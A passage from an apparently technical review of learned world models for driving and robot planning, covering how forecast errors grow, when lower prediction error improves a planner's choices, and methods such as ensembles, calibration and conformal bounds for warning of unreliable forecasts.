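| Cosmos-v2.5 | 126.3 | 116.1 | 189.3 |
| Orbis | 239.1 | 180.5 | 99.7 |
| Epona | 123.6 | 373.0 | 93.9 |
| Orbis 2 | 187.5 | 98.0 | 46.5 |

A model's six-second score is a poor guide to its later performance. Cosmos beats Orbis 2 on six-second forecasts of turns, but its FVD rises by about 570 between the first window and the last, compared with about 140 for Orbis 2. Good results on one dataset also may not carry over to another. Epona, trained only on nuPlan and one other dataset, ranks first of the six models on nuPlan turns and last on Waymo.

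The slope alone can mislead, because a model that starts badly has little room to get worse. One experimental version of Orbis 2 had almost the same slope as the preferred design at that scale (48.4 versus 47.9), but its FVD over 16 seconds was much worse (490 versus 209).

Two design choices account for much of the stability. One is diffusion forcing, which adds a random amount of noise to each training frame so the model learns to work from imperfect input. Mittal and colleagues trained one part of the model this way and then finished with teacher forcing. The slope was 47.9, compared with 107.2 for teacher forcing alone with the same model size, data and computing power. They have not established why this works, but suggest that the noise may act like extra training data.

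The other choice is to take fewer steps. One predictor forecasts the coarse layout of the scene twice a second, and another fills in the frames at ten per second. A three-second coarse forecast then takes six passes instead of thirty, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. A single detailed predictor at ten frames per second had a slope of 101.6. Running the coarse predictor at ten frames per second raised the slope to 137.1, and its forecasts tended to show the car stopping, probably because its latents were too coarse to capture the small movement between neighbouring frames.

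FVD does not measure whether the car follows a sensible path, so Mousakhan and colleagues recovered ten-second paths from generated videos of turns and counted how many were close to a real one. Judged by shape alone, 47% of paths were close for Orbis, 39% for Vista and 33% for GEM. When speed also had to match, the shares fell to 41%, 25% and 27%. Mousakhan and colleagues add that other vehicles in the videos sometimes break traffic rules and that repeated samples do not seem to match the true probabilities of different paths.

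Unusual commands also increase error. When Orbis 2 received the original speeds and turning rates for six-second drives, its path was off by 1.24 metres on average. Raising the speed by half increased the error to 1.70 metres, and raising the turning rate by half increased it to 2.38 metres. The original commands are an easier test because the opening frames contain clues about where the car is going.

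### What the camera did not record

Some errors have causes outside the predictor. Zhu's formal description of the problem allows for hidden information, chance, and an environment whose rules are unknown.

A longer history can sometimes supply missing information. Two of Li and colleagues' generators left the lamp motionless at 60° in every test that started from a single frame, which doesn't show speed, but made it swing when given two seconds of history. Zhu points out that past transitions can also help identify the environment. For example, a car's response to earlier braking can suggest that the road is icy.

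In other cases, only a better sensor would help. Kang and colleagues show a ball approaching a gap of nearly its own width, where a difference of about a pixel determines whether it gets through. The model's video looked plausible but had the wrong outcome.

Even with both remedies and more training, a model may still be unable to predict that a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, or that a driver who has not yet signalled or slowed plans to turn. Longer forecasts cover more of these events. If a forecast covers five parked vans, and each has an independent one in ten chance that somebody steps out from behind it, the chance that nobody steps out is only 59%.

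## Does a lower prediction error lead to better decisions?

A lower prediction error helps a planner only if it improves the comparison between candidate plans. The planner scores each plan's predicted outcome, for example by the remaining distance to a goal, and picks the plan with the best score. It can still choose well with poor forecasts if they rank the plans correctly. A low average error doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the forecast may be wrong for the plan the planner picks.

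### How much a planner can lose

You and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let $J(a)$ be the true cost of plan $a$ and $\hat{J}(a)$ its predicted cost. The planner picks $\hat{a}$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while the plan with the lowest true cost is $a^*$. If $g$ is the largest difference between predicted and true cost among all the candidates, then

$$J(\hat{a}) - J(a^*) \leq 2g$$

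The proof takes three steps. The true cost of the chosen plan is at most $g$ above its predicted cost. That predicted cost is no higher than the predicted cost of $a^*$, or the planner would have picked $a^*$. Finally, the predicted cost of $a^*$ is at most $g$ above its true cost. Together,

$$J(\hat{a}) \leq \hat{J}(\hat{a}) + g \leq \hat{J}(a^*) + g \leq J(a^*) + 2g$$

The loss can be as large as $2g$. If two plans have true costs of 0 and 2 and the model predicts 1 for both, then $g = 1$, and a planner that picks the second plan loses 2.

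The average error on recorded clips cannot replace $g$. A low average can still include one very large error, and it does not cover states missing from the clips, such as the flooded street. Many candidate plans lead to such states. For example, drivers almost never steer at a parked van, but a planner that tries random steering commands needs a forecast of what would happen if the car steered at one.

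Whether the model overestimates or underestimates a plan's cost also affects the decision. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost out of 300. The best two plans have true costs of 1 and 1.1, and the model predicts every cost correctly except one. If it overestimates the cost of the best plan by 100, the planner picks the second-best plan, which costs 0.1 more. If it instead predicts a cost of 0 for a plan that truly costs 100, the planner picks that plan, which costs 99 more than the best one. The average absolute error over the 300 plans is one third in both cases.

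You et al. call a plan that looks good but is bad a "hole". A planner searches for the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to find holes. Their statement that only underestimates affect the loss is slightly too strong, since the overestimate in the example caused a loss of 0.1. But if a model never underestimates a cost, the chosen plan cannot turn out worse than predicted, which is what a safety engineer most wants to know.

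*VPTwin* (2026) gives a small example with a real robot. A planner that checked its plans only in simulation approved five plans that then failed, four for grasping a cup and one for a drawer. All its mistakes were optimistic, since it never rejected a plan that would have worked.

### Three training runs are too few

You et al. trained three models with the one-step objective on the block-pushing task PushT. The models had validation losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Models with almost the same prediction error can therefore differ considerably in how well they work for planning.

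The three runs show very little about whether loss and success rate are correlated. Three success rates can be ordered in only six ways, so even if success had risen each time loss fell, chance alone would produce that order one time in six. The losses were also so close together that other differences between the runs could easily hide a real relationship.

You and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.024 between validation loss and success across all their runs. A second score, which measures how well rollouts match real outcomes in states the planner can reach, correlated with success at 0.62. If these figures come from the twelve runs in the main comparison, approximate 95% intervals would be −0.6 to 0.6 for the first and 0.05 to 0.9 for the second. The intervals overlap widely, and the runs cover two different tasks. Selecting models by the second score did no better than selecting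 them by success. You and colleagues call for at least five seeds before treating the differences as established.

Artificial systems with known equations gave clearer results. The planner's loss was zero when its plans stayed in familiar states or when the system was linear. When plans left the familiar states, the loss rose from 0.61 to 11.9 as the system became more nonlinear. A version of the limit that also accounts for how errors grow during a rollout put the maximum loss in those two cases at 20.5 and 564. The actual losses were below these limits, but the limits were more than 30 times as large, which is too loose to certify a car.

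### Errors that all actions share

Suppose a pedestrian has just stepped out from behind the van. Braking would stop the car 4 metres short of the pedestrian, and continuing would hit the pedestrian, a gap of 0 metres. Two models each forecast the gap for both actions, and the planner picks the action with the larger forecast gap.

| | Gap if braking | Gap if continuing | Mean squared error | Planner's choice |
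|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 m | 0 m | | |
| Model A | 7 m | 3 m | 9.0 | Brake |
| Model B | 2.0 m | 2.1 m | 4.2 | Continue |

Model B has less than half the error of model A, but it leads the planner to hit the pedestrian. Model A's predictions are 3 metres too optimistic for both actions, so the predicted difference between the actions is still correct.

Min and colleagues split the error into these two parts. For $K$ candidate plans with true outcomes $z_j$ and predicted outcomes $p_j$, whose averages are $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{p}$,

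$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \bar{p}-\bar{z}\rVert^2}_{\text{common to all plans}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar{p})-(z_j-\bar{z})\rVert^2}_{\text{different between plans}}$$

For model A, the common part is 9 and the other part is 0. For model B, the common part is 0.0025 and the other part is 4.2025.

Model A is still unsafe for some uses. If the car follows the rule "continue if the gap exceeds 2 metres", it will continue with either model A's forecast of 3 metres or model B's forecast of 2.1 metres. A model can rank two actions correctly if it gets the difference between their outcomes right, but checking one action against a fixed safety limit requires an accurate forecast for that action. An engineer who tests a world model only by the planner's choices could approve model A and then use it in a collision warning system, where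 it would fail.

The same distinction explains why the theorem's limit can be higher than the actual loss. Model A is wrong by 3 metres, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 6 metres, but the planner loses nothing. Adding the same amount to every predicted cost never changes the planner's choice, so the error shared by all the predicted costs can be subtracted before applying the theorem. The limit then falls to 0 for model A and to 4.1 metres for model B, where the actual loss is 4 metres.

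An error in the latents that is common to all plans can still change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line and two plans truly end at 1 and 3, so the first is better. If the model places both outcomes 3 units too low, at −2 and 0, the second plan appears to reach the goal exactly. Min and colleagues show that the effect on the planner's choice depends on the direction of the common error relative to the differences between the plans, so the size of the error alone is a poor guide to its effect.

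### Which part is worth repairing

To compare the two parts in practice, Min and colleagues tested four families of latent world model (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on the PushT, TwoRoom, Reacher and Cube tasks. They ran the same 300 action sequences in the simulator and in the models from each of 256 starting states per task. They then corrected one part of the error at a time, using true outcomes that a real planner would not have.

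The common part of the error was larger than the differences between plans in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting the differences helped decisions more. It ranked the plans more accurately by their true distance from the goal, and the 30 plans that looked best ended closer to the goal. For DINO-WM on Reacher, the rank correlation was 0.24 higher after correcting the differences than after correcting the common part, even though far more error remained. Correcting the common part was not clearly better in any combination, but many of the other comparisons were inconclusive.

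These proportions depend on which plans are compared. The 300 sequences came from the last round of a planner's search, when the remaining candidates are probably similar. In another test with four sampled action sequences per start, the part of the error that differed between plans made up most of the total in 15 of 16 combinations. Results from a separate study of LeWorldModel favoured correcting the common part on PushT and Reacher. Developers therefore can't assume that either part always deserves priority.

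On some tasks, even perfect predictions would not make a planner rank plans correctly. Min and colleagues replaced LeWorldModel's predicted latents with the latents of what actually happened. The rank correlation between latent distance and true distance rose from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher and from 0.19 to 0.63 on PushT, but it stayed near zero on Cube. Distance between latents was a poor measure of physical distance for the plans tested on Cube, so a better predictor would not have helped the planner rank them.

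Training a model to predict the differences accurately has not yet led to a confirmed improvement in planning. Min and colleagues compared six objectives in 72 training runs, then tested three of them in closed loop, where the planner acted, received the result and planned again. On Reacher, one objective reduced the error in predicted differences by 8.4%, but success changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). None of the new objectives clearly beat ordinary training with the same number of updates.

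Squared error may be part of the problem, because a model that is uncertain about the direction of an action's effect can lower its error by predicting a smaller effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on PushT reduced the predicted differences between actions from 71% to 25% of their true size at twenty steps. Planning success also fell by 6.6 points, but the experiment does not show that the smaller differences caused the fall.

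### Errors in things that matter to the task

An error can also be harmless because it concerns something irrelevant to the decision, such as the colour of the parked van. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six affect the task, including the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six are distractions.

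One experiment used models with known errors, made by adding noise to chosen numbers. Two of these models had almost identical total errors, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose errors were all in the distracting numbers, and 37% of the time with the one whose errors were mostly in the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers.

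Much of the second correlation follows from the design, because the planner ignores the distractions. Among the seven models that learned from data, neither measure reliably ranked the models by success, and on both measures lower error tended to go with less success. One model had the lowest error of the seven in the relevant numbers but succeeded only 4% of the time. It was trained without the distractions, so its rollouts drifted into states that were not in its training data.

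Another learned model failed because its training data, 12,000 random moves, seldom included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the model predicted a "carrying" value of 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The model therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. The model's average errors were still small because pickups were so rare. A driving model could fail in the same way if pedestrians seldom stepped into the road in its training clips.

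Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the grid world, a colour indicated which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise in that colour succeeded 97% of the time on the original task but only 82% on the new one. A developer would therefore need to know a car's task before deciding which errors to count.

### Video scores and robot performance

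In *Action-conditioned Benchmarking of Robotic Video Prediction Models*, Serra Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2019) found a similar mismatch in video models. They trained a network to infer a robot's movements from predicted frames. The network did poorly on frames from some models with high image-quality scores, which suggests that those models did not show the effects of actions correctly.

Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) measured planning success directly in *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*. Their benchmark has 11 kinds of simulated robot task and keeps the planner fixed, so only the video model changes. They trained two video models, FitVid and SVG′, to minimize squared pixel error, either alone or combined with the perceptual score LPIPS at a small or large weight. The table shows FVD (lower is better) and planning success on two tasks.

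| Model and training | Push block off table: FVD | Success | Open slide: FVD | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitVid, pixel error only | 20.5 | 50% | 15.1 | 38% |
| FitVid, small LPIPS weight | 9.8 | 75% | 10.2 | 36% |
| FitVid, large LPIPS weight | 7.3 | 83% | 9.8 | 13% |
| SVG′, pixel error only | 18.3 | 47% | 22.5 | 58% |
| SVG′, small LPIPS weight | 11.0 | 68% | 4.9 | 10% |
| SVG′, large LPIPS weight | 18.9 | 20% | 22.6 | 10% |

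FVD was a good guide to success on the block task. On the slide task, ranking the first five models in the table by FVD gave the exact reverse of their ranking by success, and the model with the best FVD succeeded only 10% of the time. Tian and colleagues show one reason for such failures. A model can generate a sharp video in which the slide moves by itself, so the planner can choose actions that don't push it.

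More recent closed-loop tests also support measuring how well a model predicts the effects of actions. *World-in-World* (2025) found that whether the video followed the commanded action mattered more for success than visual quality, which did not guarantee success. Further training on videos with recorded actions also improved success more than switching to a better pretrained video generator. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that visual plausibility is only a weak indicator of usefulness for control.

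### Does the simulated traffic respond to the car?

In driving, a world model can score well overall even if its simulated vehicles fail to respond to the car whose software is being trained. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi et al., 2025) examines world models that generate the movements of all road users, including that car. Such a model can make a scene look realistic by coordinating everyone's movements. In one example, the simulated car passes through an intersection and the vehicle behind follows safely. When the researchers make the car stop at the yellow light, as it did in the recording, the vehicle behind drives into it. Software trained in this simulation could learn that stopping at a yellow light causes collisions.

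The test runs each scene twice, once with the model controlling all road users and once with the car replaying its recorded path. Each run gets a realism score based on speeds, distances, collisions and similar quantities. If the score falls by more than 0.05 with the recorded path, the scene counts towards the simulation confusion rate. If the other road users' realism rises by more than 0.05, the problem was probably how the model drove the car in the first run, and the scene counts towards the policy confusion rate.

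| Model | Realism score | Simulation confusion | Policy confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% | 6.3% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

GUMP is more realistic than TrafficBots by the standard score, but its confusion rate is twice as high. SMART does best on every measure, so realism and responsiveness don't have to conflict. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's result to training on recorded histories instead of its own rollouts. They also retrained TrafficBots with randomly chosen road users following their recorded paths. This cut the confusion rate from 16.7% to 7.2% but slightly lowered the standard score, to 0.655, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the improvement.

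### Actions that fit the forecast but miss the goal

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, looked for the mismatch in individual actions. They took a recorded start, action and outcome, and slightly changed only the action given to the model. The model's forecast for the changed action was often closer to the recorded outcome than its forecast for the real action. But when they executed the changed actions in the simulator, the results were on average some distance from that outcome. A planner with the recorded outcome as its goal would therefore have ranked a worse action above the real one.

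An ideal predictor would not do this on average. If $\mu(a)$ is the average next latent after action $a$, an ideal squared-error predictor outputs $\mu(a)$, and replacing the real action $a_t$ with $a$ raises its expected error by

$$\lVert \mu(a) - \mu(a_t)\rVert^2$$

This can't be negative, so the real action always has the lowest expected error, possibly tied with others.

The mismatch comes partly from how the test works. Replaying the real action in the simulator reproduces the recorded outcome exactly, so no other action can do better. The search also adjusts the action to reduce the model's error, and it will usually find some improvement unless the forecast is already perfect. Testing whether correcting the mismatch improves planning gives more useful evidence.

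Wang, Gao and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the changed actions have a lower average error than the real ones. LeWorldModel's success rate rose from 67% to 72% on Reacher and from 81% to 83.2% on PushT. The largest gain was SMWM's, from 82% to 95.8% on a strict version of TwoRoom. Success rates rose in all twelve comparisons, but each comparison used only one trained model per condition, tested with several planner seeds. The gains of 2 to 3 points on PushT were much smaller than the 14-point range that You and colleagues found on that task between models trained with the same objective but different seeds, so the comparisons should be repeated with several training seeds.

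### Where better forecasts do help

The theorem implies that if the predicted cost is close to the true cost for every candidate plan, the chosen plan must be close to the best. Tian and colleagues tested the extreme case of perfect prediction by giving the planner the simulator in place of a learned video model. The best learned models came close to the simulator on an easy button-pushing task, but the simulator did significantly better on most of the other tasks, so better forecasts could still improve results there.

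Accuracy also helps when the differences between models are large and the plans are short. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, with one-step errors of 83%, 41% and 12% of the persistence baseline's error. With a goal 25 steps away, success rose from 78% to 84% and then 94% as the error fell. With a more distant goal, the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions, and the most accurate version did worst.

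Beyond some point, more accuracy also makes no difference to the decision. In the grid world, position errors too small to put the agent or the key in the wrong cell did not affect the planner's choice. Larger errors did, and they did more harm when the planner looked further ahead. If a car must choose between stopping 4 metres short of someone and hitting them, an error of 10 centimetres in each predicted gap would not change which option ranks higher, but the same error could matter when the car squeezes past the van.

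Predicting relevant quantities more accurately can improve decisions even on familiar data. You et al. trained a model so that a simple linear formula could recover the physical state from each predicted latent. Success rose by 7.8 points on Cube and 5.0 on TwoRoom, where there was most room for improvement, and by 2.8 on PushT and 1.2 on Reacher. The smaller gains are uncertain because there were only two to four seeds per task.

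Some developers use a world model to compare robot controllers rather than to choose each action. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates over 12 pairs of controller and task, compared with 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Adding recordings of failed attempts to the training data raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it also reduced how much the model overestimated success. According to the fitted lines, a controller that never succeeds in reality would have a simulated success rate of about 18% without the failure data and 11% with it.

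## Can anyone tell in advance when a forecast will fail?

A world model that sometimes makes bad forecasts can still be useful if the planner gets a warning before acting on one. The warning can come from the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, or from a separate predictor trained on records of where the model succeeded and failed.

### Spread, disagreement and stated confidence

With a model that samples, an engineer can draw several forecasts from the same starting point and measure how much they differ. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, built a method on this idea, S-QUBED, for video models that start from a text prompt. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of the prompt, and the video model generates ten videos from each. The method then adds up two kinds of spread:

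$$h(V\mid \ell) = h(V\mid Z) + h(Z\mid \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the original prompt, $Z$ a detailed version of it, $V$ the video and $h$ the entropy. The last term is large for a vague prompt such as "a cat doing something". The term before it is large when the same detailed prompt leads to very different videos. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar attribute this variation to gaps in the model's knowledge.

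They tested the method on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2 with prompts from two video collections. Higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy, which they measured by using a trained network to score how similar the generated video was in meaning to the real one. The relationship was significant at the 99% level for one collection but only at 89.9% for the other. The result, which they call calibration, is a rank correlation. It shows that prompts with higher uncertainty tend to produce less accurate videos, but it does not give the probability that a particular video is right.

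Spread also has two weaknesses as a warning for a car. First, a model with the right probabilities would show a pedestrian at the parked van in one forecast out of ten, and S-QUBED would count that variation as missing knowledge although no training could remove it. Second, spread can be small when a model is consistently wrong. When Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein" on a beach, the model showed Albert Einstein, and the spread would be small if every sample showed him. Likewise, a model that never generates pedestrians would show the same empty street in all ten forecasts, so the spread would give no warning.

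An ensemble can separate chance from ignorance. Developers train several models from different random seeds and compute

$$\text{disagreement} = \text{entropy of the average forecast} - \text{average entropy of the forecasts}$$

If two models both give the pedestrian a chance of 0.1, the average forecast has the same entropy as each model's own forecast, 0.325 nats, so the disagreement is zero. The uncertainty then comes from the street. If one model is certain that a car will skid on a flooded road and the other is certain that it won't, the average forecast is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model's own entropy is zero, so all the uncertainty is disagreement. But models trained on the same clips can make the same mistake. If none of the clips contained a pedestrian, all the models may predict "nobody".

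Ensembles also take a lot of computation. Video models typically have billions of parameters, and in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider it generally impractical to run several copies or many passes. Their method, C³, adds a small network that takes the video model's internal features and the robot's action as input. For each small piece of each predicted latent, the network outputs the probability that the error will be below a chosen threshold. A single run produces both a video and a confidence map, which the decoder turns into a picture with the doubtful areas in red. In one test, the video model generated a green object that wasn't really in the robot's gripper, and the map marked that area red. It also marked areas hidden behind the robot's arm. A car would need the same kind of warning about the area hidden behind a van.

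The confidence values were only weakly related to the errors. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 in the version with one fixed threshold and −0.17 in the version that accepts any threshold. In a third version, which sorts errors into bands, higher confidence went with larger errors until Mei, Yin and colleagues excluded the bands for large errors. They attribute this positive correlation to a shortage of large errors in training. All three versions still had low calibration error, which is possible because calibration does not measure how well a model singles out bad forecasts.

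### Stated chances and observed frequencies

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events that it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. Suppose that a model gives the chance of a pedestrian on 1,000 approaches to parked vans, on streets that differ in how busy they are:

| Stated chance | Approaches | Pedestrian appeared | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 |
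| 20% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts $n_b$ in each group $b$ out of $n$ in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{stated}_b - \text{observed}_b\rvert = 0.6\times 0 + 0.3\times 0.10 + 0.1\times 0.20 = 0.05$$

The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap, here 0.20.

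A model that gave a 10% chance on every approach would have a calibration error of zero, because pedestrians appeared on 100 of the 1,000 approaches. But it would not help a driver tell a risky street from a quiet one. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell streets apart. Lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.0865, compared with 0.090 for the model that always answers 10%, because it separates risky streets from quiet ones well enough to outweigh its poor calibration.

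Its calibration is also easy to repair. Replacing every "20%" with 10% and every "60%" with 40% reduces the calibration error on these data to zero and the Brier score to 0.0795. This is called post-hoc calibration, and engineers fit the corrections on recordings they kept out of training. It corrects the probabilities but can't add information, so a model that doesn't distinguish between two streets still won't do so afterwards.

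### A bound from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin around the next forecast. Suppose an engineer wants a margin that contains the true position of a car one second ahead 90% of the time:

1. Train the model and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on 99 new recordings and note the position error in each.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest as the bound. Suppose it is 0.6 metres.
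5. Report the next forecast as the predicted position plus or minus 0.6 metres.

The next recording will bring a hundredth error. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the order from smallest to largest. The error exceeds the bound only if it takes one of the last ten places, so the margin holds with a probability of at least 90%. With $M$ past errors and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$, the rank to take is

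$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil = \lceil 100\times 0.9\rceil = 90$$

The argument assumes nothing about the model. A bad model meets the target too, with a wide margin.

However, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the forecast always fails in the case that matters. In the van scene, the model that always forecasts "nobody" has an error of 0 when the street stays empty and 1 when a pedestrian steps out. If a pedestrian appeared on 9 of the 99 calibration runs, the other 90 errors are 0. The 90th smallest error is therefore 0, and the procedure gives "nobody" with no margin. That forecast is right on 90% of new approaches, which meets the guarantee, but it is wrong every time a pedestrian appears.

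With ten pedestrians in the calibration runs instead of nine, only 89 errors are 0 and the bound rises to 1. The margin then includes both outcomes, so it is always correct but gives no information.

An engineer can reduce the problem by calibrating separately for groups that the car can recognize beforehand, such as school streets and quiet streets. But the engineer can't do this for approaches on which somebody will step out, because the car can't identify them from the footage in time.

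The guarantee also fails when conditions change, because a new case is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. If pedestrians step out three times in ten at school closing time, the "nobody" forecast with a margin of zero covers only 70% of approaches. The drop does not show up in the calculation and can be detected only by collecting new outcomes.

C³ has the same limitation, and Mei, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that its theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. They also tested it outside that distribution, on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They changed the background, lighting, clutter, target objects or look of the gripper, and recorded ten runs for each change. In the examples they show, the red areas match the parts of the video that went wrong, and under unfamiliar lighting they spread as the picture got worse. These results are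 encouraging, but 50 runs in one toy kitchen can't establish how the method would behave on a road.

### The chance of staying safe

A warning system may not need to determine whether every part of a forecast is right. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) uses the latest camera images to estimate the chance that a machine will be safe a certain number of steps from now. The predictor only monitors the machine, which already has a controller that turns images into actions.

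One study compared two kinds of pipeline. A direct ("monolithic") pipeline is a single network that maps recent images to a verdict of safe or unsafe. In a world-model ("composite") pipeline, a world model forecasts the future image or latent, and a second network, the evaluator, judges whether the forecast looks safe. The researchers tested both on a simulated racing car, which is safe while on the track, and a simulated cart balancing a pole, which is safe while the pole is within 6 degrees of vertical. They chose simulations partly because recordings of real driving contain few safety violations to learn from.

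Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin found that world-model pipelines got worse faster than direct pipelines as the horizon grew. They had expected the opposite, that direct pipelines would do well at short horizons and lose at long ones, because a direct pipeline never learns how the system moves. They attribute the world-model pipelines' faster decline to the difficulty of learning latent dynamics that stay coherent over many steps. On the racing car, however, the world-model pipelines less often misclassified an unsafe situation as safe. Surprisingly, direct pipelines did about as well when trained on data from a mixture of controllers as when trained on data from the one they had to monitor. Evaluators that assessed latents without decoding them did particularly badly, which is evidence that the latents had lost information about safety.

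The longer journal version, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, reverses the main finding and concludes that world-model pipelines perform better at long horizons. It adds newer world models, including one that combines discrete latents with a transformer, and a physical test with Donkey Cars, small camera-driven racers that are safe while they stay in the right-hand lane. The table shows results at the longest horizon for each system. F1 combines the share of "safe" verdicts that were correct with the share of safe cases that the pipeline recognized, and a perfect score is 100%. The table also gives calibration errors before and after post-hoc calibration for a direct convolutional network and for the world model with discrete latents.

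| System and horizon | Best direct F1 | Best world-model F1 | Calibration error, direct | Calibration error, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 steps | 75.1% | 79.0% | 0.139 → 0.009 | 0.052 → 0.0002 |
| Cart pole, 30 steps | 95.2% | 95.2% | 0.739 → 0.006 | 0.259 → 0.011 |
| Donkey Car, 90 steps | 77.2% | 77.2% | 0.280 → 0.075 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

World models perform clearly better on the racing car and equally well on the other two systems, so the evidence for the reversal comes from one simulated system. None of the pipelines was reliable enough for a safety engineer to use at these horizons. Even the lowest rates of calling an unsafe case safe were 34% for the racing car, 28% for the cart pole and 37% for the Donkey Car.

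The predicted probabilities of safety were more reliable than the safe-or-unsafe labels. Post-hoc calibration reduced the error in all six cases in the table, though the errors remained largest for the physical cars. Both papers conclude that when the future is very uncertain, it is better to predict a chance of safety than a label. In the van example, a prediction of "90% safe" can be exactly right even though the label "safe" is wrong one time in ten.

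Both papers add conformal bounds to these probabilities, but base them on groups of forecasts. A single run ends safe or unsafe, so the error in a stated chance of 90% can't be measured on that run alone. The researchers sort the forecasts by stated chance into bins of equal size and draw many random samples of cases from each bin. For each sample, they measure the gap between the average stated chance and the share of runs that stayed safe, and they use the conformal rule to pick a bound from these gaps. In the journal version, the target was 95%, and the bounds contained the true gap 96.2% of the time for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the Donkey Car. The average bounds were 9, 4 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

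A forecast of "90% safe, plus or minus 9 points" means that between 81% and 99% of runs with similar forecasts should stay safe, but it doesn't indicate which runs will fail. The guarantee applies to the particular set of binned data the researchers sampled from.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* suggests that the intervals will widen when the car meets an unfamiliar situation, but the method does not ensure this. The researchers compute each bin's bound beforehand, so an unfamiliar scene gets a wide interval only if its score falls in a bin with a large bound.

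The same paper measures how much a shift in the images can increase the evaluator's errors. The evaluator was trained on real images, but world models distort the images they forecast. On the racing car, it misclassified 0.4% of unsafe cases as safe with normal images and 52.8% with strongly distorted forecasts. The paper's remedy needs no new labels. For each image, the system makes several altered copies, for example rotated or with changed contrast, and adjusts the evaluator slightly so that its classifications of the copies become more confident and more alike. This lowered the error rate to 7.1% on the racing car, with smaller drops from 21.5% to 16.7% on the cart pole and from 18.3% to 9.2% on the Donkey Car. Because the adjustment doesn't check whether the classifications are correct, it could also increase confidence in one that is wrong on every copy.

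### A world model with readable states

Mao and colleagues, whose measure of distance between object centres was described earlier, tried to remove the evaluator in the same study. Their "foundation world model" uses two large pretrained models with no further training. The segmentation model used for that measure locates the objects' centres, and these positions serve as the latent. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or Google's Gemma, then predicts the next positions from a text description of recent positions and actions. A fixed rule classifies the state as safe or unsafe. For instance, a simulated lunar lander must stay between 8 and 12 on a horizontal scale from 0 to 20.

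On the lander, a standard world model classified every unsafe run as safe. Its F1 score was still between 0.78 and 0.86, because a pipeline that always predicts "safe" is right about every safe run. Anyone who chose a warning system by F1 alone could pick one that never gives a warning. With four input images, the GPT-3.5 version classified fewer than 1% of unsafe runs as safe at every horizon, but it gave many false alarms. At 60 steps, it classified no unsafe runs as safe, but its F1 was 0.59, which means it must have classified more than half of the safe runs as unsafe.

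The advantage did not carry over to the cart pole. From 20 steps ahead, the Gemma version labeled every unsafe run safe, and at 30 steps the GPT-3.5 version mislabeled 77% to 100% of them, depending on the input. A safety rule is easy to apply to readable positions, but it can't give a warning if the forecast positions are wrong. The foundation model also outputs only labels, so its user gets no probability to calibrate.

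### Predictors outside the model

All the confidence values and spreads above come from the model that makes the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a second, separate predictor, which estimates whether a system will succeed at a task and ignores what exactly the system will output. The paper defines unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that such a predictor can achieve. In its simplest form,

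$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p}\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S\big(\hat{p}(V\mid i,s,u),\,v\big)\right]$$

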